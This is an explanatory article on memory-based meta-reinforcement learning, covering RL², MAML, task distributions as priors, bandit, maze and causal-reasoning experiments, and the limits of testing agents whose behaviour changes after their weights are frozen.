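# Memory-based meta-learning: how agents learn to adapt quickly, and what that means for safety

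## What it means for an agent to learn how to learn

Memory-based meta-learning trains artificial agents to learn unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. The agent is usually a neural network with some form of memory, and its designers train it on many related tasks instead of one. After training, they freeze the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The agent can still learn because its memory retains traces of recent experience, which alter what it does next. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with mazes in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. An agent trained to find rewards in a single maze learns the solution to that maze, whereas an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones.

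### Tasks, episodes and trials

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

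Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in one environment, and the resulting policy may be of little use in another. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen, where the pots could be in any cupboard. Training the robot from scratch in every home would take too long and might be dangerous, since its behaviour early in training is random. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains it in many kitchens so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

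Each kitchen is a task, which is an environment with its own rules and rewards, some of them hidden from the agent at the start. The task distribution is the set of tasks used in training, with the probability of drawing each. In practice, the tasks usually share the same possible states and actions but differ in what earns reward, how the environment responds, or where the agent begins.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from its starting state to its end. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defines a trial as a series of episodes on the same task. The agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next and loses it when the trial ends. These terms vary between papers. Beck and colleagues also call a trial a "lifetime", while *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls the whole span an "episode" and uses "trial" for a single choice within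 it.

Designers score the agent on the whole trial rather than on any one episode. They can count every reward from the first step, or leave a few early episodes unscored so the agent can explore. An agent trained with unscored episodes learns to take more risks early on, because bad outcomes in those episodes don't lower its score.

### Why a hidden task calls for memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current state contains everything a policy needs. This stops being true once tasks differ in ways the agent cannot observe. One example is a slot machine with two levers (a "two-armed bandit" in the literature), each of which pays one unit with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The machine looks the same before every pull, so a policy that responds only to what it currently observes must treat every pull the same way. If each payout rate is equally likely to lie anywhere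 between 0 and 1, such a policy averages 50 units over 100 pulls, whichever lever it favours. A player who knew in advance which lever was better would average about 67. An agent without that knowledge can make up part of the 17-unit difference only by using its own record of pulls and payouts.

Beck and colleagues formalize this by treating the hidden task as part of the state. The true state is then a pair (M, s), where M is the task and s is what the agent can observe. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The best policy for such a problem must depend on either the whole history or a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything in the history needed to choose the best next action. For the two levers, the counts of wins and losses on each lever are enough. The history must include rewards, because without them the agent could not tell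 a good lever from a bad one.

### One trial with two levers

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this game. In a recurrent network, the internal activations at one step feed into the next, and those activations are its memory state. Before each pull, the network received its last action, the reward that followed, and the number of the pull. Each trial lasted 100 pulls on one pair of levers.

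Suppose that in one trial the left lever pays 30% of the time and the right lever 70%. The agent's memory state starts at its reset value, so the agent makes its first choice without any evidence about this machine. It pulls the left lever and gets nothing. That result enters the network and shifts its activations, which makes the right lever the more probable choice. The agent pulls the right lever, and it pays. The agent may try the left lever a few more times, but after a few dozen pulls it almost always chooses the right lever.

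A simple estimate of a lever's payout rate is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which is the expected rate if all rates were equally likely at the start. One miss on an untried lever lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. A miss on a lever with 14 wins in 20 pulls lowers it only from 0.68 to 0.65. A miss should therefore make the agent switch levers early in the trial but hardly affect its choice later. The network does not have to store these numbers, but its activations must lead to equally good choices.

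The weights don't change during the trial. When the trial ends, the activations reset to their starting values, so the agent starts the next one with no information about the new pair of levers.

To check that such learning takes place, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights, and ran the trained agents on 300 new trials. The agents lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this game. This comparison slightly favors the networks because it averages the best five of 100 training configurations, although the researchers chose the five on one half of the trials and scored them on the other. Stronger evidence is that performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else.

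### What outer training changed

Outer training, also called meta-training, slowly changes the weights across many tasks. Inner adaptation is the fast change in behaviour within a trial. In the two-lever experiment, outer training ran for 20,000 trials, during which a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights so that choices that brought more reward became more probable. An untrained recurrent network's activations also shift after every pull, but these shifts don't help it make the next choice.

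Each trial drew new payout rates, so storing one trial's rates in the weights would not have helped in the next. Knowing how far to trust a short lucky streak and when to stop trying the worse lever did carry over between trials. Duan and colleagues describe the result as a "slow" algorithm that sets the weights and a "fast" one whose working state is stored in the activations.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues separates the two kinds of knowledge. Each trial had eleven levers and five pulls. One lever, the same in every trial, gave a small reward whose size identified which of the other ten was the target. The target gave a reward of 5 and the remaining nine gave 1. On the first pull, the informative lever had an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other lever, so an agent seeking immediate reward would have avoided it. The trained agent pulled it first and then pulled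 the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. Outer training could build the informative lever's position into the weights because it never changed, but the target's position changed in every trial and could only be in the memory state.

The same division holds in richer settings. Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow in which monkeys had to work out which of two new objects hid food. Their agent saw two unfamiliar photographs, one of which always brought a reward when chosen. The first choice was a guess, but after that a successfully trained agent picked the rewarded photograph every time, even with photographs held out of training. With the better of two network designs, 43% of training runs reached this level.

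In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, each trial had two episodes, with the walls and the target in the same place for both. The agent saw only camera images. On small mazes it had not met in training, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had learned in the first. But it sometimes lost track of the target and searched again, and when the researchers extended the trial to five episodes, the later routes were slightly longer than the second, at 42.6 to 43.9 steps.

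Meta-learning needs much more training data than ordinary learning. It also fits the learning procedure itself to the training tasks, and Beck and colleagues warn that this may make the procedure less general.

### Adaptation that changes the weights

The main alternative is to adapt to each task by changing the network's weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training will do well on any task in the distribution.

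For each training task i, the method first gathers some experience with the current weights θ. It then takes a step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i (in reinforcement learning, the expected reward with its sign reversed) and α is the size of the step. Next the method gathers fresh experience with the adapted weights θᵢ′ and asks how a different starting point would have improved the result after adaptation. The outer update is

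θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

where β is a second step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the original θ. In one test a simulated four-legged robot had to run either forwards or backwards, with the direction chosen at random for each task. Using 40 attempts per step, it adapted to the required direction within a few steps, much faster than a robot that had simply trained on all the tasks beforehand.

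MAML and memory-based agents both have an outer and an inner learning process. In MAML, the inner process is gradient descent, a rule that people designed and understand fairly well, and training chooses only its starting point. In a memory-based agent, training produces the adaptation rule as well. This lets the agent adapt faster, because it can respond after every step, while MAML has to wait for complete episodes to update. However, according to Beck and colleagues, gradient descent can under specific conditions learn tasks from outside the training distribution, where a memory-based agent may generalise poorly.

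A developer who has to inspect the agent can store and test the new weights that MAML produces before using them. The developer can also store a copy of a memory state, but the agent's own memory will change with the next observation.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. The earliest work that Finn and colleagues cite on methods that learn their own update rule is by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, from 1987. In 1990, Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell published a paper whose title states the central claim, that fixed-weight networks can learn. A 1996 report by Schmidhuber and two co-authors combined meta-learning with reinforcement learning. It did not use a neural network, but Wang and colleagues believe that it introduced the term "meta-RL".

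Wang and colleagues trace their approach to *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), in which Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a recurrent network on sequences of examples. Each sequence came from a different mathematical function, and at every step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. With practice on one family of functions, the network learned each new function in that family faster, and after enough training it could do so with its weights held constant.

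In 2016, Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, independently extended this to reinforcement learning. Both gave the network the agent's last action and the reward it earned in place of the correct answer. A reward shows only how the chosen lever did, so the network has to learn how to explore as well as how to draw conclusions. Duan and colleagues worked mainly with tasks that had little structure in common, and showed that a learned procedure could come close to the best hand-designed ones. With five levers and 100 pulls, their agent averaged 78.7 units against 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index, but with 50 levers and 500 pulls it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. Wang and colleagues focused more on tasks with regularities the agent could exploit, such as the informative lever.

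*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a recent survey, treats MAML and RL² as the first landmarks of the two families and traces the memory-based family to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose system. The survey also notes that large models increasingly show, without special training, behaviour that researchers once had to engineer, and that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning.

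### What a test of fixed weights leaves open

A memory-based agent's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen, because it depends on the agent's history. The weights determine what the agent will do after every possible history, but a test can sample only some of them. In the two-lever game, each pull has four possible results (two levers, two outcomes), so 100 pulls can unfold in 4¹⁰⁰ ways, a number with 61 digits. Counting only the wins and losses on each lever reduces these to 176,851 cases, but this works only if the agent treats histories with equal counts alike, which training does not guarantee. Ortega and colleagues note that a trained network often distinguishes more memory states than it needs, and that training runs from different random starting points can produce different sets of states. If an observation arrives in a memory state where it never arrived during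 training, the agent's behaviour depends on how well the network generalises. Ortega and colleagues are particularly concerned about sequences longer than those in training.

A developer can let the agent adapt during the test, as Wang and colleagues did in their 300 trials. Such a test is good evidence of how the agent will handle new levers drawn in the same way. It is much weaker evidence of how a robot cook that passes inspection in a showroom will behave after a month in somebody's home. By then the robot still has the weights the inspector approved, but with a memory state that no inspector has seen. The same problem can affect agents that weren't designed to adapt. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can also arise spontaneously when an agent with limited memory trains on a single long stream of data, and that its designers then cannot easily control what it learns to learn.

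The safety question is what we can know before deployment about how such an agent will behave after it learns something its testers did not teach it.

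## Choosing the tasks to train on

Developers cannot test a memory-based agent after every possible history, but they choose its training tasks, which largely determine what it can learn quickly. The distribution of these tasks acts as the agent's prior, the Bayesian term for the probabilities assigned to possible answers before seeing any evidence.

### Why the task distribution acts as a prior

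In each training trial, a program draws a task θ with probability P(θ). The network sees the observations that the task produces but never θ itself. Ortega and colleagues point out that, from the network's side, the next observation after a given history then arrives with probability

P(next | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · P(next | θ, history)

Bayes' rule gives a prediction that averages the predictions each task implies, weighted by how probable the task is given the history. A network that learns to predict well across many trials has to approximate this average, even though nobody wrote the rule into the network. An agent trained for reward learns from trials with the same statistics. Its ideal is the Bayes-optimal agent, which achieves the highest expected return possible when given the task distribution but not the current task. Real agents get near this ideal only if the network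 has enough capacity and training goes well.

In the two-lever game, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the prior. The estimate (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) is right when designers draw payout rates evenly between 0 and 1. If they drew only rates of 10% and 90%, equally often, one win would raise the ideal estimate from 0.50 to 0.82 instead of 0.67, so the agent would settle on a lever sooner. But if that agent then met a lever that pays half the time, each win would multiply the odds in favour of 90% by nine, and each miss would divide them by nine. A surplus of ten wins after 100 pulls is not unusual, and it would put the odds in favour of 90% at about 3.5 billion to one, even though the true rate is 50%. More pulls would not fix the error, because the prior gave the true rate a probability of zero.

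When training does include a task, the task's frequency limits how much the ideal predictor can lose while identifying it. We can measure this loss in bits, with one bit lost whenever the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of one half. Over a whole trial, it loses at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits more than a predictor given the task from the start, where P(θ) is the task's share of the training distribution. This limit is 3 bits for a task that makes up an eighth of the distribution, and about 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth.

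A task's frequency also affects how much a failure counts, because training minimises the average loss. Even a disaster in a rare task barely changes that average. Ortega and colleagues warn that the resulting strategies ignore risk and are brittle when the training simulator doesn't match the world exactly. They suggest changing the task probabilities in response to the agent's results, which could mean training more often on the tasks it handles worst.

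### From a wanted capability to a set of tasks

Designers usually start with a capability they want the agent to have. Ortega and colleagues asked what property the tasks need so that the learned strategy has that capability. They knew of no formal language for answering this question in general. A workable approach is to build tasks in which an agent with the capability earns more reward than the best possible agent without it.

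Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, did this for reasoning about cause and effect. Each trial used a new network of five variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Every possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 59,049 different networks. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its direct causes, plus a little noise. One variable, which had no causes in the network, was hidden from the agent.

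The agent had four unrewarded steps to gather information. On the fifth step, the environment forced one visible variable to −5, and the agent could see which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, and picking at random among the unforced variables earned about 0. To do better, the agent had to predict how the forced change would affect the rest of the network.

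Correlations are a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Suppose a variable P raises both X and Y. If X is very low, P and Y are probably low too. But if someone forces X down, P and Y don't change. An agent that knew only the correlations would wrongly expect Y to be low and avoid it.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained recurrent agents in three versions of the game, froze their weights, and tested them on 408 networks held out of training:

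- **Observing.** The agent chose a variable and saw a sample from cases in which that variable happened to equal 5. It earned significantly more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone (p = 0.00006, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference). The advantage appeared only when the forced variable had a direct cause, which is when observing a value and forcing it have different implications.
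- **Intervening.** The agent set its chosen variable to 5 and saw the consequences. Overall it did only marginally better than the observing agent (p = 0.06). The gain was clear (p = 0.00001) in trials where a hidden common cause linked the forced variable to others, a case in which observation alone generally cannot settle what causes what.
- **Answering "what if".** The agent intervened as before, but the final question was what would have happened on the previous step under a different intervention. The same random noise applied to both steps, so an agent that worked out the noise could use it. This agent beat the intervening agent (p = 0.00002), and only where several variables tied on average, so that the noise decided which was highest.

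In all three versions, agents that chose what to observe or change did better than agents that chose at random. So outer training had taught them to pick informative experiments as well as to interpret the results.

The gains appeared only in the cases where causal reasoning helps. This is better evidence than the averages, since a general improvement in play would have raised scores in other cases too. The design also ruled out some shortcuts. The agent experimented with values of +5 but faced a final value of −5, so it could not repeat a remembered result. The researchers held out every relabelled copy of each test network from training, so the agent could not have seen the same structure with different labels. Still, the test networks came from the same generator as the training networks. They were small and the main ones were linear, although the agents ranked in the same order with six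 variables. The experiment is evidence of what the agents can do on such networks, but it does not show how they do it.

### When learning does not pay

Training on varied tasks does not guarantee that an agent will learn to adapt. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) analysed a game with two levers in which the best strategy is sometimes to ignore all evidence. One lever always pays 0. At the start of each trial of T pulls, the game draws the other lever's average payout μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Individual payouts from that lever vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ.

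These three numbers stand for the main choices a task designer makes. A larger σₚ means more uncertainty about which lever is better. A larger σₗ makes the task more complex, in the sense that the agent needs more pulls to find out. T is the agent's lifetime.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain lever n times and then commits to whichever lever looks better. Its expected return is

R(n) = −n + (T − n) · E[μ · 1(μ̂ > 0)]

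where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after n pulls, and 1(μ̂ > 0) equals 1 if that estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. Each trial pull costs 1 on average. In return, the agent can collect μ on every remaining pull if the lever looks good. An agent that never tries the uncertain lever gets exactly 0, so learning is worthwhile only if R(n) is positive for some n. The formula gives these results for four cases:

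| σₚ | σₗ | T | Tasks in which the uncertain lever is better | Best number of trial pulls | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 16% | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 16% | 0 | 0 |

With σₚ = 0.5 there is little to learn, because the safe lever is nearly always the right choice. In the last two cases, knowing μ would help the agent in about one task in six, but finding it out would lose more reward than the agent could expect to regain within the trial. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that a fixed habit is the best response both to things that never vary and to things that take too long to learn.

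They then trained recurrent agents across a grid of values for σₚ and σₗ. They measured exploration by counting how often the agents pulled the uncertain lever in test trials where it was always worse. The agents behaved much as the formula predicts, with a sharp boundary between those that explored and those that never did, and the boundary moved as the lifetime grew. An agent from the non-learning side of the boundary kept choosing the safe lever even in tasks where the other lever was better.

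Near the boundary where learning becomes the better strategy, the task distribution no longer determines what kind of agent training produces. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point, in settings where learning was slightly better. Some networks learned to explore, while others never pulled the uncertain lever. Developers working near this boundary have to test the particular network they will deploy, because an average over training runs may not describe any single network.

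Lifetime had a similar effect in a maze with three rewards. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of 5 places, and a large one in any of 11. Agents trained on short trials walked straight to the small reward every time. Agents trained on longer trials first searched for the medium reward, and those trained on even longer trials first searched for the large one. Agents also did worse when the test trials were longer or shorter than the training trials.

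A designer who wants a robot to adapt before it damages anything will train it on short trials. But short trials favour fixed habits, so the robot may explore too little to detect that its situation has changed.

### Checking that the tasks require inference

A designer can measure whether a set of tasks rewards adaptation. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example of a task that a memoryless agent cannot solve. The agent chooses 0 or 1, a hidden setting is also 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point when the two differ. If the hidden setting is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and stays the same for ten attempts, an agent without memory averages 5 points. An agent that remembers its first result averages 9.5, because only its first choice is a guess. An agent told the hidden setting earns all 10.

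The memoryless and informed agents provide lower and upper reference points for performance. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "memory-improvable" if there is a performance gap between two such agents that are otherwise roughly equal. Without that gap, a good score doesn't show whether the agent adapts.

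The ceiling needs to be chosen carefully, because an agent can rarely match the score of one that knows everything. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the hardest version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A second version adds a record of all earlier shots, and a third also reveals the ships. With perfect memory, an agent playing the hardest version would match the score of the second version but usually not the third. Similarly, an agent in the two-lever game can't reach the 67 units, because it uses up pulls finding the better lever.

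In an unfair comparison, the ceiling agent can score below the agent it is meant to limit. In tests with simulated walking robots, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only the robot's position often outscored memoryless agents that saw everything. The network type mattered more than the missing information. Network width and the number of parallel simulations also changed the results. Tao and colleagues recommend using the same general settings for every agent in a comparison, chosen so that both the floor and the ceiling agent can learn. One way to do this is to use the same recurrent design for every agent, erasing its memory at every step for the floor and adding the hidden parameters to its input for the ceiling.

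Dasgupta and colleagues had both reference points. For the lower one, they used two agents without memory. One scored −1.247, no better than random, and the other scored 0.080 by avoiding the forced variable. For the upper one, they calculated the best possible score for a player who knew the true network.

### Hidden parameters that leave little to infer

Many developers vary a simulator's physics from trial to trial, for instance by changing masses or forces, and assume that the agent must then infer the current values. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that this assumption can fail, either because the hidden parameter hardly affects what happens or because the agent's current state already reveals it.

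Their measure, predictive headroom, is how much knowing the hidden parameter θ would improve a prediction of the next state s′ made from the current state s and action a. This is the conditional mutual information I(θ; s′ | s, a).

One test used a small grid world with a hidden wind that pushed the agent in some direction. Across all positions, with every wind equally likely, knowing the wind was worth 0.871 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At the positions the agent visited, the figure fell to 0.620, partly because walls blocked the wind there. It fell to 0.077 once Smirnov and colleagues also accounted for what each position revealed about the wind. For example, an agent that has drifted into the eastern corner can tell the wind's direction from its position, without using memory.

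In another version, the agent's actions failed with a hidden probability. Headroom was again low, at 0.055, but here it had been only 0.062 to begin with. A designer would therefore have to give the failures larger effects, whereas in the windy grid it helps to keep evidence from building up in the state. When the researchers moved the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps, headroom in the windy grid rose from 0.078 to 0.411, and moving it every two steps raised headroom to 0.723. Such resets need to cover every part of the state that carries evidence. In a third environment, where a hidden force pulled on a moving point, changing only the position raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.143. Setting the velocity to zero as well raised it to 0.473, because the velocity had also carried evidence about the force.

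Smirnov and colleagues used random actions and trained no policies. They note that a trained agent would visit different states, so headroom would have to be measured separately for it. Headroom also measures only prediction, not reward. In the grid with failing actions, the agent should head for the goal whatever the failure rate is, so inferring that rate would not have been useful even if headroom had been large. A designer therefore still needs to compare the returns of memoryless and informed agents.

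### Changing the task while the agent is in it

Most training keeps the hidden parameters fixed throughout a trial, so the agent's prior also comes to include the assumption that they don't change. When a lever's payout rate is fixed, old pulls are as informative as recent ones. An agent that has learned to weight them equally will be slow to notice when a lever breaks. If a lever has paid 70 times in 100 pulls and then breaks, the fixed-rate formula brings the estimate down to 0.50 only after 40 misses in a row.

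Real conditions change. Biedenkapp separates changes that the environment imposes, such as a robot stepping from pavement onto grass, from changes that the agent causes, such as its battery running down. Changes imposed by the environment tend to be rare and abrupt, while those the agent causes tend to be gradual. A designer who wants an agent to respond to either kind has to include it in the training trials at a realistic rate.

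In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) changed physical parameters during training episodes, by smooth oscillation, slow drift or sudden jumps, and then tested the agents with the parameters held constant. In a game of balancing a pole of hidden length on a cart, agents trained on the best schedule scored 463, compared with 410 for agents trained with the length fixed within each episode. In a car-racing game with an off-centre load, the scores were 592 and 104 respectively.

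These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Mráz and Biedenkapp searched many schedules and picked the winners by the same test scores they report. When the load sat off-centre along the car's length instead of its width, only three of nine types of schedule beat fixed training. A more important limitation for memory-based agents is that the trained policies had no memory. The results suggest that varying the parameters makes a fixed behaviour more robust, but they don't show whether it teaches an agent to notice a change and adapt to it.

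### Recognising a badly chosen set of tasks

Comparing the trained agent with its memoryless and informed counterparts separates several design failures that look alike from a single score.

| Design failure | How the three agents score | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy suits every task | All about the same | The informed agent acts the same way whatever parameters it receives |
| A cue reveals the task at once | All about the same | The informed agent acts differently in different tasks, and removing the cue lowers the memoryless agent's score |
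| Learning costs more than it earns within the trial | Trained and memoryless agents about the same, informed agent well above | An agent that trains on longer trials starts to explore |
| Too few tasks | Trained agent well above the memoryless one on training tasks | The trained agent's score falls sharply on new tasks |

The third pattern can also appear when the tasks are fine but the training run failed, as happened with some of Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 networks. Repeating the run from several starting points helps distinguish a failed run from unsuitable tasks. Cues that merely coincide with reward are a separate problem, since they can give the agent the wrong goal.

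Training on too few tasks is the easiest failure to miss, because the agent performs well on the training tasks. An agent trained on eight equally likely mazes needs only three bits to identify which one it is in. It can look around, recognise the maze and follow a stored route. It uses its memory and beats a memoryless agent, but it has not learned to explore a maze it has never seen. Only testing on held-out tasks reveals this, and those tasks must differ from the training tasks in more than their labels, as Dasgupta and colleagues ensured with their networks.

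The number of tasks needed depends on the tasks and the amount of training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent relied on a vast generated space of tasks, but more tasks are not always better. Mráz and Biedenkapp varied the number of pole lengths in training from 1 to 61, keeping the number of training steps constant and, when there was more than one length, the range as well. When the length stayed the same throughout each episode, scores peaked at around three lengths. That result is for a memoryless policy trained for 150,000 steps. A memory-based agent has to learn a procedure that works for lengths it has not met, and with only three lengths in training it could learn to recognise each one instead.

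## Building and training the agent

Besides suitable tasks, a developer needs a training procedure that gives an agent credit for learning within a trial, and a memory that can hold what the agent learns. RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, remains a common template. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps RL²'s inputs and division into trials but uses a very different memory.

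### The RL² procedure

1. Draw a task from the task distribution.
2. Set the memory state h to its starting value. Fill the inputs for the last action, the last reward and the end-of-episode flag with placeholders.
3. Start an episode. At each step, give the network the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and the flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. From these inputs and h, the network computes a new h and a probability for each action. Draw an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
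4. When the episode ends, start another on the same task without clearing h. Continue until the trial has had its full number of episodes.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a large batch of tasks, using the same weights throughout.
6. Adjust the weights so that actions followed by a higher return over the rest of the trial become more probable. Then go back to step 1.

To use the trained agent on a new task, the developer runs steps 2 to 4 and leaves out the weight update.

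Any general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm can do step 6. In a basic version, the weights move in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (Gₜ − V(hₜ))

averaged over the batch. Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the trial. V(hₜ) is a prediction of Gₜ. If the action led to more reward than predicted, the update makes it more probable in similar memory states. The predictor needs a memory too, because an agent that has already found the target can expect more reward than one that is still searching. Duan and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network for both.

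Each choice in the procedure prevents a particular failure:

| Choice | Purpose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the memory between episodes | Later episodes can use earlier results | The agent starts every episode with no information about the task |
| Clear the memory between trials | Every task starts from the same memory state | The agent favours a lever because it paid on the previous machine |
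| Feed in the last reward | The network receives the result of its choice | The agent can't tell a good lever from a bad one |
| Feed in the last action | The network can link the reward to a choice | The network outputs only probabilities, so it can't tell which lever was drawn and paid |
| Feed in the end-of-episode flag | The network can recognise a restart | A jump back to the start looks like an effect of the last move |
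| Score the whole trial | Early exploration gets credit for later gains | The agent takes whatever pays best in the current episode |

Wang and colleagues also gave their agents the number of the current pull. This matters because an untried lever may be worth testing on the third pull of 100, but after the last pull there are no pulls left in which to use the information.

The developer also chooses how far back the training signal travels. Suppose the agent sees something in the first episode that it needs in the third. The update has to trace the third episode's result back through every intervening change of memory to adjust the weights that stored the information. Wang and colleagues traced results back through all 100 pulls of a trial. If a developer cuts the trace at the end of each episode, the memory still carries over, but the network isn't trained to store what it will need in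 later episodes.

Training takes a lot of computation because of this tracing. Memory states also go out of date whenever the weights change, because the old weights produced them, so Najar and colleagues recompute the memory from the recorded interactions before each update. They process a trial's episodes in order instead of sampling steps at random, which roughly halves the update time.

### When exploring pays

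Suppose the agent makes one choice in each episode. It can take a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0.6, or pick one of two boxes. One box gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Each box is equally likely to be the good one, and the good box stays the same for the whole trial.

If the trial has only one episode, the safe option is best because it gives 0.6, while a box gives 0.5 on average. With three episodes, the agent can open a box in the first and learn which one holds the reward, since an empty box means the reward is in the other. It then collects 1 in each remaining episode, for an average total of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, compared with 1.8 from the safe option. An agent without memory would average only 1.5 from the boxes, so the safe option is still best for it.

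Now suppose that training multiplies the value of reward by g for each episode of delay. Exploring wins when

0.5 + g + g² > 0.6(1 + g + g²)

This simplifies to g + g² > 0.25, so exploring is better when g is above about 0.21. Setting g to 0 is the same as scoring each episode separately, and the best agent then never opens a box.

Developers can set g too low by accident, because many training algorithms apply the discount at every step. With a discount of γ per step and L steps per episode, g is γᴸ. A typical γ of 0.99 brings g below the threshold once episodes last more than 156 steps. An agent trained on the same three choices would then learn to play safe only because each choice took more steps to carry out.

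Even with the right discount, training can get stuck on the safe option. An untrained network ignores its memory and picks all three options about equally often, which earns 0.53 per episode on average. If it opens a box first and then continues at random, its total reward for the trial averages 1.57, compared with 1.67 if it takes the safe option first. The first updates therefore push it away from the boxes. Exploring becomes the better choice only when the network uses what it finds to earn over 0.05 more in each later episode.

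Until then, something has to keep the agent opening boxes. In their lever experiments, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for keeping the choice of action random and reduced it to zero over the course of training. Without enough randomness, an agent can settle on the safe option before it learns to use what it finds in the boxes. This may have happened to some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks that never explored even though learning would have earned more reward.

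In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested how repeated tasks, memory and the discount contribute to exploration. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from its recent history. The two settings were a game with three levers and a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find. In the scores below, 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that knows the task. Context length is measured in tokens, the units in which the model reads its history.

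| Training condition | Three levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens, g = 0.9 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| A new task every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 64 tokens of context | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of context | −0.052 | not reported |
| g = 0 | about the same | 0.408 |

The agent did no better than random play when it lacked either repeated tasks or enough memory. The discount mattered in the grid task but hardly at all in the lever task. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its history, much as if it were sampling from the possible payouts. This would resemble Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout rate for each lever and pulls the lever with the highest draw.

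A simpler explanation is that short-sighted play loses little reward in such games, because no lever offers a known, safe reward. In Duan and colleagues' game with five levers and 100 pulls, always choosing the lever with the best record earned 74.8 units, compared with 74.7 for Thompson sampling. The lever result is also harder to interpret because Rentschler and Roberts filled the model's context with random play before each test.

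### Choosing a memory

A memory has to preserve evidence long enough for the agent to use it, at a cost the developer can afford at every step.

| Memory | What it holds | What increases the work per step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU | A fixed set of numbers, updated at every step | Nothing | New evidence can overwrite old evidence |
| Transformer context | A record of recent steps | The number of steps kept | Older steps drop out when the context is full |
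| Episodic recall | An LSTM state, plus saved states from earlier tasks | The number of saved states | A misleading cue can bring back the wrong state |
| METTA | A small network that changes during the episode, plus one summary per episode | The number of episodes | Details missing from the summaries are lost |

**LSTM and GRU.** Both are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. An LSTM updates its memory cₜ as follows:

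cₜ = iₜ ∘ c_new + fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁

Here c_new is new information, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The gates iₜ and fₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1. iₜ sets how much new information enters, and fₜ sets how much of the old memory is kept. A GRU works similarly but has fewer gates. Wang and colleagues' lever agents had 48 LSTM units, while Duan and colleagues used 256 GRU units.

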